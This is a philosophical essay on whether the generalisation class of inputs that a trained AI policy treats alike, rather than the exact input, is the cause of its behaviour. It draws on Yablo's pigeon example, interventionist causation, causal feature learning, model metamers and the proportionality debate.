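# Whether the category a trained AI policy responds to causes its behaviour, and how reasons can be attributed to opaque policies

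## What the question is, and the background it needs

Sophie is a pigeon in a philosophical example. A trainer has taught her to peck at red things and nothing else. She comes upon a scarlet tile and pecks at it. Scarlet is a shade of red, so the tile has both properties, and the puzzle is which one made her peck. The philosopher Stephen Yablo introduced her in 1992, in work on whether mental states can cause anything if brain states already cause it all. Later versions use different objects, such as a tile in Rubenstein (2023), *Cohesive proportionality*, and a target in Woodward (2021), *Proportionality*, but this doesn't affect the puzzle. The puzzle depends on how Sophie would have responded to other colours. She would still have pecked if the object had been crimson, but not if it had been blue, as Touborg (2022), *Relativizing proportionality to a domain of events*, explains.

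A neural network could take her place. A camera photographs the tile, the network receives the photograph as several thousand numbers, and its output determines whether a mechanical beak moves. The network has learned from photographs of red and non-red tiles, and the beak moves when the network receives this photograph. One candidate cause is even narrower than scarlet. It is the exact array of numbers from the camera, which reflects details such as the glare in one corner and will probably never occur again. Another candidate, wider than scarlet, is the whole class of photographs at which the beak would have moved. That class may coincide with what people call red, or it may include some oranges and exclude some pinks.

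When a language model refuses a request or a self-driving car brakes, something in the input makes the difference. An observer wants to know how to describe it and whether it makes sense to call it the agent's reason.

### Policies, training and generalisation

A policy is the function that maps what an agent observes to what it does. Nobody can write down Sophie's policy. A network's policy is a long chain of arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, called parameters, adds up the results, and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function. The next layer does the same with those results, and the last layer produces the output. A very small policy for tiles could take three numbers, the amounts of red, green and blue light (r, g and b, each between 0 and 1), and compute the score r − g − b. If the score is above zero, the beak moves.

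Developers usually set the parameters through training rather than by hand. In training by examples, the parameters start out more or less random. The trainer supplies a photograph of a tile with the right answer, "peck" or "don't peck", and a formula measures how far the network's output is from that answer. The training program uses calculus to find which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, makes those changes, and moves on to the next tile, often for millions of rounds. The word "red" appears nowhere in this procedure, which gives the network only photographs and corrections.

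In training by reward, or reinforcement learning, the agent acts, at first with a good deal of randomness, and then receives a numerical reward for how well things went instead of being shown the right answer. The training program makes an act more likely if more reward than usual followed it, and less likely otherwise. Sophie was presumably trained this way, with grain as the reward. Developers of today's chatbots combine the two methods. They first train a network to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, then adjust it with worked examples and rewards. Here too the trainer may have a category in mind, but the agent receives the reward, not the category.

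Generalisation is what the policy does with inputs that it never met in training. The three-number policy shows why this is a separate matter from success in training. Compare it with a rival that counts green twice, r − 2g − b:

| Tile | r, g, b | r − g − b | r − 2g − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet | 1.00, 0.14, 0.00 | 0.86 (peck) | 0.72 (peck) |
| Crimson | 0.86, 0.08, 0.24 | 0.54 (peck) | 0.46 (peck) |
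| Green | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 | −1.00 (no peck) | −2.00 (no peck) |
| Cyan | 0.00, 1.00, 1.00 | −2.00 (no peck) | −3.00 (no peck) |
| Orange | 1.00, 0.65, 0.00 | 0.35 (peck) | −0.30 (no peck) |

A trainer who used only the scarlet, crimson, green and cyan tiles would find no fault with either policy, but the two respond differently to orange. Whichever policy the training produced, the trainer's idea of red did not help determine its response to orange.

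### Why a readable network can still be opaque

Anyone can see what the policy responds to when it has three inputs and a one-line formula, but this is hard to see even in a small network. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) print an entire network with four inputs, two layers of four units and one output, joined by thirty-six weights, a third of them zero. Few readers would gather from these numbers that the network checks whether its first two inputs match and whether its last two match, and then whether both comparisons came out the same way.

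To find this out, one has to work through the layers. In the first layer, one unit holds x₁ − x₂ if that is positive and zero otherwise, and a second unit does the same for x₂ − x₁. The two units hold equal values exactly when x₁ and x₂ are equal. The information that the inputs match is therefore in the relation between the two units, and someone who studied either unit alone would miss it. Large language models have billions of parameters, and nobody arranged them to be easy to interpret.

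Geiger and colleagues begin with a thought experiment in which scientists can record every neuron in the brain at any level of detail and alter any of them at will. Many authors have argued that even then, scientists would be far from a good explanation of thought. Researchers already have this access to artificial neural networks, and only computing resources limit what they can do with it. The abstract of AI3SD's recorded talk *Interpreting opacity* describes the resulting puzzle, which is that leading designers call their systems opaque even though people know everything that goes on inside these networks, and usually know the training data and design decisions too.

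Much of the puzzle goes away once we specify what we don't know about a policy. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard distinguishes two kinds of opacity and traces each to just one of five properties that deep networks commonly have. For questions like the one about Sophie, a policy is opaque if its parameters are available but people can't tell from them which features of the input it responds to. Secrecy is a different obstacle, because a company could end it by publishing the parameters and the policy would still be just as opaque.

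### Causes as difference-makers

If reading the parameters does not settle what caused the beak to move, one can try changing things. A long tradition in philosophy holds that if C causes E, then one can change E by changing C in the right way, and this idea is even more settled among people who design experiments. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward gave it its present form, which centres on the notion of an intervention.

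The need for some care about "the right way" shows up in a case with three variables, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses. Air pressure (Z) affects both the reading of a barometer (X) and whether a storm comes (Y). The barometer has no influence on the storm. To keep the arithmetic easy, let each variable be 1 or 0: Z = 1 if the pressure is low, X = 1 if the barometer reads "low", Y = 1 if there is a storm. The causal model then consists of two equations, one for each variable that depends on another:

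- X = Z
- Y = Z

Suppose that pressure is low on three days in ten. Someone who only watches the barometer will see a storm on every day it reads "low", so the probability of a storm given that reading is 1. Now someone picks a day at random, opens the case and pushes the needle to "low". In the model, this means replacing X = Z with X = 1 and leaving Y = Z unchanged. The storm still depends on the pressure, which is still low on three days in ten, so the probability of a storm is 0.3, the same as if nobody had touched the needle. Pearl marks an intervention with a "do" operator, so P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is 1, but P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.3. The reading predicts storms but does not cause them. Intervening on Z would change both X and Y.

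The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines an intervention as setting a variable from outside, overriding its equation while every other equation stays in force. An intervention can therefore change only what is causally downstream of that variable. In the entry's example, a gas grill has its knob on high. If someone pours in kerosene and so sets the flame to low, the meat comes out rare instead of well done, but the gas level remains high.

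Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock set out conditions that an intervention must meet. When an experimenter swaps Sophie's tiles, the experimenter alone must determine the colour of the tile. The swap must not affect her pecking by some other route, as it would if the rustle of a glove made her peck. The choice of tile must not depend on anything that also influences pecking, so bringing out the red tiles whenever Sophie looks hungry would invalidate the test. The other causes of pecking, including her hunger, must stay the same.

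Most of this is easy with a network. An experimenter can set the input numbers directly and rerun the same policy from exactly the same state, which is impossible with a pigeon. But it can still be hard to change one feature alone. Replacing a photograph of a scarlet tile with one of a cyan tile changes the brightness and reflections as well as the hue. If the pigeon then doesn't peck, the experimenter has shown that something in the swap mattered, but not yet that it was the hue.

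Critics have objected that this account of causation is circular, because an intervention is itself a kind of cause. The circularity does mean that the account can't define causation in non-causal terms. But we can still use it to answer the question about Sophie, because an experimenter can know that a swap of tiles meets the conditions without already knowing whether colour affects pecking.

### Level, reason and evidence

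Interventions alone do not settle whether the paint chip's being red or its being scarlet causes Sophie to peck. McDonald shows this in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims* by describing the same chip with two variables. One has only the values "red" and "not red", and the other has a value for every exact shade, such as taupe, scarlet, cyan or crimson. Woodward's basic test counts a variable as a cause if at least one intervention on it, in some background circumstances, would change the effect. Both variables pass, because changing "not red" to "red" makes Sophie peck, and so does changing taupe to scarlet. The second variable passes even though changing taupe to cyan makes no difference, since the test requires only one change that does.

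If a peck counts as 1 and no peck as 0, the effect of a change is the difference between the two outcomes. Changing the tile from cyan to scarlet has an effect of 1 − 0 = 1, while changing it from crimson to scarlet has an effect of 1 − 1 = 0. So whether the tile's being scarlet made a difference depends on what colour it would otherwise have been. This raises the question of how specifically to describe the cause. Yablo's answer was red, because scarlet adds detail that the peck did not depend on. For a network, the options range from the exact input, through the class of inputs it treats alike, to the human category closest to that class.

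Whether a cause is also a reason is a separate question. If a gust of wind knocked Sophie's beak against the tile, the wind would cause the contact, but nobody would call it her reason for pecking. A fault in a memory chip could likewise move the mechanical beak without being a reason. Someone could fully answer the question of level, by finding exactly which class of photographs moves the beak, and still doubt that a network has reasons at all.

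There may be a definite fact about what an agent responds to even when an observer has no evidence of it. Yablo's *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers* mentions another pigeon, which has learned to peck at crimson patches of any shape. Both this bird and Sophie peck at a crimson patch, so an observer can tell them apart only by showing them a scarlet patch, which only Sophie pecks. An observer may lack such evidence because nobody has run the right test or because nobody knows which test to run. A network's internals can provide a further kind of evidence, though the thirty-six weights above suggest how much work it takes to examine them.

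The answers matter mainly for predicting behaviour in new situations. Someone who knows that Sophie responds to red can predict that she will peck at crimson and brick tiles, while someone who knows only that this scarlet tile made her peck can predict her response only to tiles of the same shade. Developers face a similar problem when they release a trained system. They have tested a minute fraction of the inputs it will meet, and their confidence about the rest is justified only as far as they know which inputs the system treats alike.

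## What a generalisation class is

A generalisation class is a set of inputs that a policy treats alike. This can mean that the policy is observed to behave the same way whenever any of them occurs, or that its behaviour stays the same when an experimenter replaces one with another. As with the barometer, observing and intervening can give different results. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) works out the difference for images, and its definitions apply to any system with large, detailed inputs.

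### Horizontal and vertical bars

The paper's running example is artificial, so that the right answer is clear from the start. A computer tosses two fair coins that nobody can see and makes a black-and-white image. If the first coin, H₁, comes up 1, the image gets a vertical bar (a complete column of black pixels). If the second coin, H₂, comes up 1, it gets a horizontal bar. A system receives the image and either acts (T = 1) or doesn't (T = 0). The system is more likely to act if there is a horizontal bar, and also if H₁ = 1, but the effect of H₁ doesn't go through the image.

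The following probabilities are made up to fit that pattern:

| Image | Chance of action when the image turns up by itself | Chance of action when an experimenter puts it there |
|---|---|---|
| No bars | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Vertical bar only | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal bar only | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Both bars | 0.90 | 0.75 |

An observer who sees a vertical bar can infer that H₁ came up 1, so the bar predicts action well. But drawing a vertical bar on a blank image does not affect the coin. H₁ is still 1 half the time, so the chance of action is the average of 0.10 and 0.40, or 0.25, the same as for a blank image. Drawing a horizontal bar raises it to 0.75.

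The formal definitions generalise the two columns. Write I for the image and H for the hidden variables that influence both image and behaviour. The *observational partition* puts images i and j in the same class if P(T | I = i) = P(T | I = j). In the table it has four classes. A *manipulation*, man(I = i), changes the pixels to those of image i and leaves the hidden variables alone, so that

P(T | man(I = i)) = Σₕ P(T | I = i, H = h) P(H = h).

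To calculate P(T | man(I = i)), the probability of the behaviour when we set the image to i, we weight each hidden state by its overall probability, P(H = h). If we only observed the image, we would weight each hidden state by its probability given that image, P(H = h | I = i). The *causal partition* puts images i and j in the same class if P(T | man(I = i)) = P(T | man(I = j)), so here it has two classes, images with a horizontal bar and images without. The *visual cause* of the behaviour is a variable with exactly one value for each causal class.

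Pixels make up a visual cause, such as a horizontal bar, in the way that atoms make up a table, so the visual cause is not a later effect of the pixels. An experimenter can't add the bar without changing the pixels, and therefore intervenes on the class by switching to an image in another class. This works because it doesn't matter which image in the new class the experimenter picks.

Many groupings of images fail that condition. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, simulated a hundred neurons, some of which respond to a horizontal bar with a joint pulse and to a vertical bar with a 30 Hz rhythm, each with probability 0.8. An image with a vertical bar produces the pulse with probability 0.8 if it also has a horizontal bar and never if it doesn't. "Show a vertical bar" is therefore an ambiguous instruction when the effect being studied is the pulse,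 though not when it is the rhythm. Classes are always relative to some behaviour, so the same images form two causal classes for the pulse alone and four for the pulse and rhythm together.

### The Coarsening Theorem

Finding the causal partition by brute force would take a separate experiment for every possible image. But in the table of bars, each of the four observational classes lies wholly inside one causal class, so merging observational classes is enough to produce the causal partition. By the Causal Coarsening Theorem, the causal partition is a coarsening of the observational one in this way for almost all probability distributions that give rise to a given observational partition. The exceptions form a set of measure zero, which takes up no volume, like a line drawn across a square that a dart thrown at random has zero probability of hitting.

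One exception arises if both middle entries in the first column, 0.40 and 0.60, become 0.50. Images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar then fall into one observational class. Manipulation still separates them, because the averages are 0.30 without a horizontal bar and 0.70 with one. Changing either 0.50 to 0.51 splits the class again and removes the exception.

The proof relies on the same fragility. Fixing how the behaviour depends on the image and the hidden variables, and how probable each hidden state is, determines each image's causal class. Only how often each hidden state produces each image can still vary. For two images from different causal classes to have the same observational probability, these remaining numbers must satisfy a polynomial equation, which holds either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero. If it held everywhere, it would hold even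 when both images arise from just one hidden state, so both would make the behaviour equally likely in that state. The same would be true of every hidden state, so the averages over hidden states would also be equal and the two images would belong to the same causal class, which contradicts the assumption. The equation therefore holds only on a set of measure zero, and because there are finitely many pairs of images, the exceptions for all pairs together also have measure zero. A further step extends the result to distributions that share a given observational partition.

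The theorem means that one experiment per observational class is enough, so the example needs only four, however many images there are. But the theorem concerns exact probabilities, and it is hard to tell 0.50 from 0.51 with a few hundred records. Near ties, unlike exact ones, take up volume in the space of distributions. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, add that "measure zero" only reassures those who accept volume as a guide to which distributions occur in the world.

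Chalupka and colleagues tried the method on the bars. They used ordinary records and the theorem to label images by causal class, then trained a small network with 100 hidden units on the labels. A second procedure took an image and looked for the most similar one that the network placed in the other class. The experimenters checked the true effect of each image it produced and added the result to the training data. At first almost 40% of the alterations failed to change the behaviour. After twenty rounds about 6% failed, and the procedure had learned to add and remove horizontal bars while ignoring the vertical ones. This shows only that the method can recover an answer the experimenters had built in.

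The second experiment studied human behaviour, namely whether a person shown a handwritten digit would say it was, for example, a 7. Each of ten networks, one per digit, altered 1,000 images to turn its digit into something else or something else into its digit. In each round, 200 online annotators typed what they saw. Five people judged each image, and the majority decided. Errors fell over the rounds, but the alterations grew larger because convincing people required changes to whole strokes. Although the networks had learned from correctly labelled digits, their boundaries initially differed from the annotators'.

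### The classes of a policy

For a policy the definitions often become simpler. Let π(a | x) be the probability that the policy takes action a on input x, and suppose that nothing else influences the action apart from independent random noise. No hidden variable then has a separate route to the action, so there is nothing to average over, and

P(a | x) = P(a | man(x)) = π(a | x).

The observational and causal partitions are the same. Two inputs are in the same generalisation class exactly when the policy gives every action the same probability on both. Observing the policy is still not enough to identify these classes, because records only cover inputs that have occurred, and several classes may fit the same training data.

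A hidden prompt can make the observational and causal classes differ again. Suppose a company runs a chatbot on two equally busy websites, and on one of them a system prompt, which users can't see, tells it to write formally. Users of that site begin with "Dear Sir", and users of the other begin with "hi". Assume that the chatbot follows the prompt and ignores the greeting. In the logs, "Dear Sir" always comes before a formal reply and "hi" never does, so there are two observational classes. If an experimenter also sends each message with the other greeting, leaving the prompts alone, each greeting gets a formal reply half the time overall, so there is one causal class. The memory of an agent that has been running for an hour can mislead an observer in the same way. If the prompt or memory is counted as part of the input, the two partitions coincide again, and the classes consist of whole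 inputs.

The classes also depend on what counts as behaviour. The tile policy that computes r − g − b puts scarlet and crimson in one class if the behaviour is whether the beak moves, but in different classes if the behaviour is the score itself, because their scores differ. This problem is severe for language models, which assign a probability to every possible next piece of text. Two different prompts will hardly ever produce exactly the same probabilities, so the definition, taken literally, would put nearly every prompt in a class by itself. In the 2016 paper, Chalupka and colleagues grant that causal classes may be barely coarser than the raw inputs, or no coarser at all.

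One solution is to choose a coarser behaviour, such as refusing or complying. Another is to allow some tolerance, as *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) does for reinforcement learning. It groups situations only if, for every action, some chosen quantity (such as the expected long-run reward) differs by at most ε between any two members. With a tolerance, however, the grouping is no longer unique. For example, if a model refuses three prompts with probabilities 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58, and ε is 0.05, the middle prompt can be grouped with either of the others, but the outer two differ by 0.08 and can't share a group, so someone has to decide which of them the middle prompt joins.

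Reinforcement learning has long used such groupings to make learning easier. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) discusses one that puts situations together if the same action is best in each, which makes the problem as small as it can be without losing the best policy. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a policy defined on groups must act the same way on all members of a group. In both cases the groups come before the policy and constrain it. With a trained network, the function that training produces determines the classes, which may be far from the ones that would serve the task best.

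### How much the class leaves out

Information theory can measure how much information is lost by citing the class instead of the exact input. Suppose Sophie meets four tiles, scarlet, crimson, green and cyan, each a quarter of the time, and she always pecks at the red ones and never at the others. Specifying which tile she met takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, while specifying only whether it was red takes 1 bit.

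Her action also has an entropy of 1 bit, since she pecks half the time. Knowing the exact tile removes all uncertainty about her action, so the tile carries 1 − 0 = 1 bit about it. Knowing only whether the tile was red is enough to remove that uncertainty, so the class carries the same 1 bit. The second bit in the description of the tile, which identifies which of the two red tiles or which of the two others it was, doesn't help predict the peck.

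| Description | Bits in the description | Bits about the peck |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tile | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Red or not | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scarlet or not | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 |

"Scarlet or not" is a more compact description than "red or not", but it loses most of the information because a tile that isn't scarlet may still be crimson. Chalupka and colleagues prove that, in general, the most compact description that keeps everything the image reveals about the behaviour consists of the visual cause and a second variable for any differences within causal classes that are merely predictive. If a policy has access only to its input, there are no such differences, so the class alone is the most compact description.

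The number of bits depends on how often each tile appears, so it would change if nine tiles in ten were cyan, but the same tiles would still belong together. The calculation holds even if citing the class explains Sophie's response only trivially, which one may suspect because the definition sorts tiles by her response.

### Categories, labels and representations

"Red" is a label that the people describing Sophie give to her class. The r − g − b policy's class also includes orange and many unnamed mixtures.

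A generalisation class also differs from a training label. The trainer labelled only the tiles used in training, whereas a generalisation class is defined for every input the policy could receive. Chalupka and colleagues observe that a standard set of labelled images is already causal data, because somebody showed each image to a person and wrote down the response. Those labels record the annotator's classes, which the network may or may not have acquired.

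A generalisation class is also distinct from a network's internal representation. The class is defined only by inputs and actions, so two networks with nothing in common inside can have identical classes. Within a single network, scarlet and crimson may produce quite different activity in the early layers and still both move the beak. However, in a network where each layer works only from the one before, two inputs that produce the same activity at some layer will produce the same activity at all later layers, and therefore the same output.

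### Inputs that only the network treats alike

Researchers have used this last fact to find out what else is in a network's classes. In colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look the same to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made the equivalent for networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They recorded a network's activity at some layer for a natural photograph. Then, keeping the network's parameters fixed, they gradually adjusted a random noise image until it produced nearly the same activity at that layer. They accepted the resulting image only if its activity matched the photograph's far better than the activity of random pairs of photographs matched, and if the network gave it the same label as the photograph.

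They did this for ten image-recognition networks and asked people to sort the results into sixteen categories, such as dog or chair. People could recognise metamers from early layers, but for the last layers their accuracy fell nearly to chance, one in sixteen, and many of the images looked like static. The networks still classified these images as accurately as they classified the photographs. Two speech-recognition networks gave the same result when listeners had to pick the word they heard from 793 options. Metamers were no easier to recognise when they came from networks trained without category labels or networks trained to rely less on texture.

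So if Sophie's replacement is an ordinary image network, the class that moves its beak probably includes pictures of static along with red tiles. Matching the activity at a late layer is a stricter test than producing the same action, so the full class is, if anything, stranger than the metamers suggest. But the search that produced these images began with noise, and a camera pointed at tiles might never capture one. Over the photographs the network will actually receive, its class could still match the human category closely. Anyone who says which class a policy responds to should therefore also say which inputs they are considering.

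Much of the mismatch is peculiar to each network. Other networks usually failed to recognise metamers made from a standard network's late layers, and their success closely tracked people's. Adversarial training, in which the network also learns from images altered to fool it, made the metamers easier to recognise, though never as easy as photographs. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) found that an image adjusted to match several convolutional networks at once stays recognisable even for late layers, whereas one adjusted to match several transformers does not. The study tested recognition by networks rather than people, but it suggests that some networks trained on similar tasks have more familiar features in common, along with oddities specific to each.

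People may have such quirks too, but Feather and colleagues could not check, because their method needs access to a system's internal activity. They argue that the quirks aren't inevitable in anything that recognises objects, since changes in training reduced them. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) altered a photograph step by step and tested when viewers could tell it from the original. Viewers were less sensitive to changes based on a network's early layers than to changes based on its late ones, which the researchers take as a sign that people and the network match less well at the early stages. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding, but *MAME* tested whether two images look the same, while Feather and colleagues tested whether people recognise them as the same kind of thing.

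Text has a looser parallel. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, searched for strings that look like garbage to people but that two language models would translate back into a given sentence. They gave the strings to five other models, all from 2024 or earlier, with ordinary questions about the content. On facts about invented entities, which no model could have memorised, the models answered 80% correctly on average, compared with 98% for the plain text and 54% for shuffled words with stray symbols. On simple arithmetic problems, the averages were 54% for the garbled text, 88% for the plain text and 27% for the shuffled words. The models evidently extract much of the original meaning, but the drop from 88% to 54% means the garbled and plain text don't belong to one generalisation class in the strict sense.

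### Whether the right classes depend on what one wants

All of this leaves some choices open, such as how to describe the behaviour and how much tolerance to allow. Kinney and Watson argue that the interests of whoever is asking should settle how coarse the classes are. Their example concerns smoking and age at death:

| Habit | Under 50 | 50–69 | 70–89 | 90 or over | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
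| Marlboro | 0.026 | 0.25 | 0.698 | 0.026 | 1,772 |
| Other brand | 0.024 | 0.25 | 0.702 | 0.024 | 1,729 |
| Nothing | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.948 | 0.001 | 1,947 |

The causal partition separates the two brands because they differ in the third decimal place, although "smoker" would be precise enough for most purposes. Chalupka and colleagues also group effects, putting two outcomes together when, under each cause, they are equally likely. In this table, that puts dying before 50 in the same group as living past 90, which hardly anyone would want.

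To get the last column, Kinney and Watson assign a utility to each pair of habit and age at death and weight it by the probabilities. Their rule puts two causes in the same class if both have the highest expected utility or if neither does. Not smoking is best here, so the brands fall into one class. Two outcomes share a class only if the agent values them equally whatever the cause, so early and late death are separate. The same approach simplified 13,140 weekly records of Pacific winds and sea temperatures. The original method found four wind patterns. For an agent who strongly prefers water near 26°C, the new method separated only the pattern associated with El Niño and grouped the rest together.

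Kinney and Watson argue that discovery always serves some goal, in reply to the obvious complaint that their method only reflects the agent's interests and discovers nothing about the world. They have a point about how much detail to keep. A passenger may care only whether a car brakes, while an engineer cares how hard, so each will want different classes from the same policy. Both can still accept the same facts about what the car would do on each input.

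But their rule goes further. If the smoker rules out quitting, Marlboro becomes the best remaining option and the two brands fall into separate classes, even though their effects on health have not changed. In one of their simulations, two causes with identical probabilities for every outcome fall into separate classes because the agent values the causes themselves differently. In Sophie's case, the rule could separate scarlet tiles from crimson ones because scarlet paint costs more. That distinction may help a trainer decide which tile to buy, but it doesn't match any difference in Sophie's behaviour, since she pecks at both.

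## Whether the class is a better candidate for the cause than the exact input

Suppose experimenters have found out exactly which photographs move the beak. The cause of any one movement could still be either the photograph's membership in that class or its exact array of numbers. Yablo's case for the class rests on proportionality, the idea that a cause should include enough detail to account for its effect and no more. Philosophers have argued for three decades about what this sensible-sounding idea requires.

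### Yablo's argument

Yablo builds his definition of proportionality from one technical notion, as Fang and Zhang explain in *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation*. A general property *screens off* a more specific one if the effect would still have happened had the general property been present without the specific one. Applied to Sophie, the argument runs as follows:

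1. If the tile had been red but not scarlet (crimson, say), Sophie would still have pecked. So red screens off scarlet.
2. If the tile had been brightly coloured but not red (green, say), she would not have pecked. The same goes for every other property more general than red, so none of them screens off red. Red is therefore *required* for the peck.
3. Red screens off scarlet, crimson and every other shade of red, so it is also *enough* for the peck.
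4. A property that is both required and enough is *proportional* to the effect. Red is proportional to the peck, but scarlet is not, because red screens it off.
5. A cause should be proportional to its effect.
6. So the tile's being red, rather than its being scarlet, caused the peck.

For a network, we can replace red with the generalisation class and scarlet with the exact input. The beak would still have moved if the camera had sent a different member of the class, and would have stayed still if the camera had sent something outside it. For a policy that either acts or doesn't, these facts follow from the definition of the class, whereas somebody had to find out the corresponding facts about Sophie. The disagreement is therefore about what "should" means in step 5, and about which more general properties we have to consider in step 2.

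### Three strengths of the claim

Rubenstein's *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* sorts the literature by what "should" means in the claim that causes should be proportional to their effects. On a metaphysical reading, proportionality bears on whether a causal claim is true. In the strict form of this view, the class caused the beak to move and the exact array of numbers did not. On an epistemic reading, which Woodward and Brad Weslake favour, both claims are true but the class explains the movement better. On a pragmatic reading, which Thomas Bontly and Cei Maslen favour, "red" is just better to say in conversation, for instance because "scarlet" would lead a listener to think the shade mattered.

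It isn't clear how strong a requirement Yablo meant proportionality to be. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, cites a 1992 passage as evidence that Yablo did not make it a condition of truth, while Fang and Zhang read him as holding that the scarlet claim is false.

The strict view does solve some puzzles. In one that Rubenstein discusses, a dog bites a terrorist's right hand, so he presses the detonator with his left, and the bomb explodes. The bite caused him to press it with his left hand, and his pressing it caused the explosion, but the bite doesn't seem to have caused the explosion. If pressing with the left hand is too specific to be a cause of the explosion, the causal chain from bite to explosion is broken.

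But the strict view also rules out things that plainly are causes. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober made this objection in 2012 with a numerical example, which Woodward accepts. A quantity X determines another quantity Y, and Y is 6 when X is either 3 or 22, as it would be if Y = (X − 3)(X − 22) + 6. Now X is set to 3 and Y becomes 6. If X had been "3 or 22" without being 3, it would have been 22, and Y would still have been 6. So "3 or 22" screens off 3, and the strict view implies that X's being 3 did not cause Y to be 6, which Shapiro and Sober find absurd.

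A defender might reply that "3 or 22" is an artificial grouping and therefore not a general property that can screen anything off. But a network's classes can look just as artificial. If a network's beak moves for red tiles and also for certain pictures of static, then by the same reasoning its generalisation class could not screen off the exact input, and the argument for the class would fail at step 1.

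Other counterexamples are less artificial. Any of several poisons would have killed Socrates, but drinking hemlock still killed him. Backups also produce counterexamples. Suppose Suzy breaks a window by throwing a rock, and Billy would have thrown one if she hadn't. If Suzy had only touched her rock, the window would still have broken, so her touching the rock screens off her throwing it. A car with an emergency system that brakes whenever the main policy fails to brake has the same structure, and nobody would conclude that the main policy never causes the car to stop. Rubenstein notes that backups are a problem for proportionality as a constraint on causation, and that Yablo knew this in 1992.

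The strict view is hard to defend against all of these cases, so the exact array of numbers probably did cause the beak to move. The remaining question is whether the class explains the movement better.

### Woodward's version and its revisions

Woodward's version of proportionality compares variables instead of properties. Both "red or not" and "scarlet or not" pass his basic test for a cause, which requires only one intervention that changes the effect. He also considers a stricter test, which requires two values of the variable such that every intervention that changes one to the other changes the effect. "Scarlet or not" fails this test because changing a tile from scarlet to crimson makes it not scarlet, but Sophie still pecks at it. Woodward thinks neither test is more correct. Under both, a true causal claim can still leave out a good deal about when the effect occurs, and he thinks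 this kind of omission is what is wrong with the scarlet claim. Claims can leave out more or less, so proportionality becomes a matter of degree.

Woodward (2010) proposed that a good causal claim should accurately convey the conditions under which each alternative outcome would occur, and nothing else. In particular, every change in the cause should change the effect. *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2014) describes a variable that satisfies this rule but is obviously too narrow. Its only values are scarlet and cyan. Sophie pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so the variable matches the effect one to one, as "red or not" does.

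Her recipe works for any policy whose action depends on its input. We can pair the actual input, described in as much detail as we like, with any single input that would have produced the other outcome. The rule doesn't distinguish this pair from the class, so it gives no reason to prefer one level to another.

Woodward accepted the objection and changed his rule. It is now that, among causal claims that pass the basic test, we should prefer those that more fully represent the pattern of dependence between cause and effect. "Red or not" is better than "scarlet or cyan", which leaves out crimson, green and all other colours. He also dropped the requirement that every change in the cause should change the effect, to accommodate Shapiro and Sober's example.

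A variable with a separate value for every shade, together with a complete list of which shades make Sophie peck, also represents the whole pattern. By Woodward's revised rule, it is therefore as good as "red or not". For a network, the equivalent of the list is the policy itself, so the rule allows us to cite the class but doesn't require it. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, is not convinced that Woodward had to concede this much, and still thinks "red or not" is better than the variable with every shade.

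Fang and Zhang offer a reason to prefer the wider description. They call the effect of showing Sophie a red tile determinate, because it is the same whichever shade the experimenter picks. Showing her a tile that isn't scarlet has no determinate effect, because the tile could be crimson or cyan, which affect her differently. On their account, the proportional cause is the coarsest variable whose values all have determinate effects. Among groupings that cover the same set of inputs, this is the causal partition that Chalupka and colleagues defined for images. Fang and Zhang also allow comparisons with variables that cover only part of the range, so "red or not" counts as a coarser version of "scarlet or cyan".

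| Variable | One-to-one rule (2010) | Fullest-pattern rule (2018) | Coarsest with determinate effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red or not | Passes | Joint best | Yes |
| Scarlet or not | Fails | Worse | No, effects not determinate |
| Scarlet or cyan | Passes | Worse | No, a coarser one exists |
| Every shade, with the list | Fails | Joint best | No, a coarser one exists |

The coarsest variable is preferable because claims about it imply claims about the finer ones, but not the other way round. Suppose a thousand photographs move the beak and a thousand don't. Then there are a million true claims of the form "this photograph rather than that one makes the beak move". If we know which class each photograph belongs to, one claim about the two classes implies all million, but none of the million implies the claim about the classes.

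This is a good argument against citing the exact input alone. It is weaker against citing the exact input together with the policy, because the policy determines the response to every photograph and so implies everything the claim about the class implies.

### Whether the preference is merely practical

Everyone in this debate agrees that people need high-level explanations because they can't calculate the behaviour of the stock market from particle physics. Franklin-Hall asks whether these explanations would still be better for someone who could. She argues that, in Woodward's framework, the more detailed explanation should usually count as better, because we can use it to answer more questions about how things could have gone differently.

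Woodward replies that an explanation has to display a pattern of dependence, and that it isn't enough for the pattern to follow in principle from a theory. In the mid-1950s Richard Feynman said that he didn't understand why superconductivity occurred, even though he had helped create the theory that describes the electrons involved. He lacked an account of which factors superconductivity depends on. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer later supplied one. Having such an account is objectively different from knowing that one could be derived, even if human limitations influence which accounts people produce.

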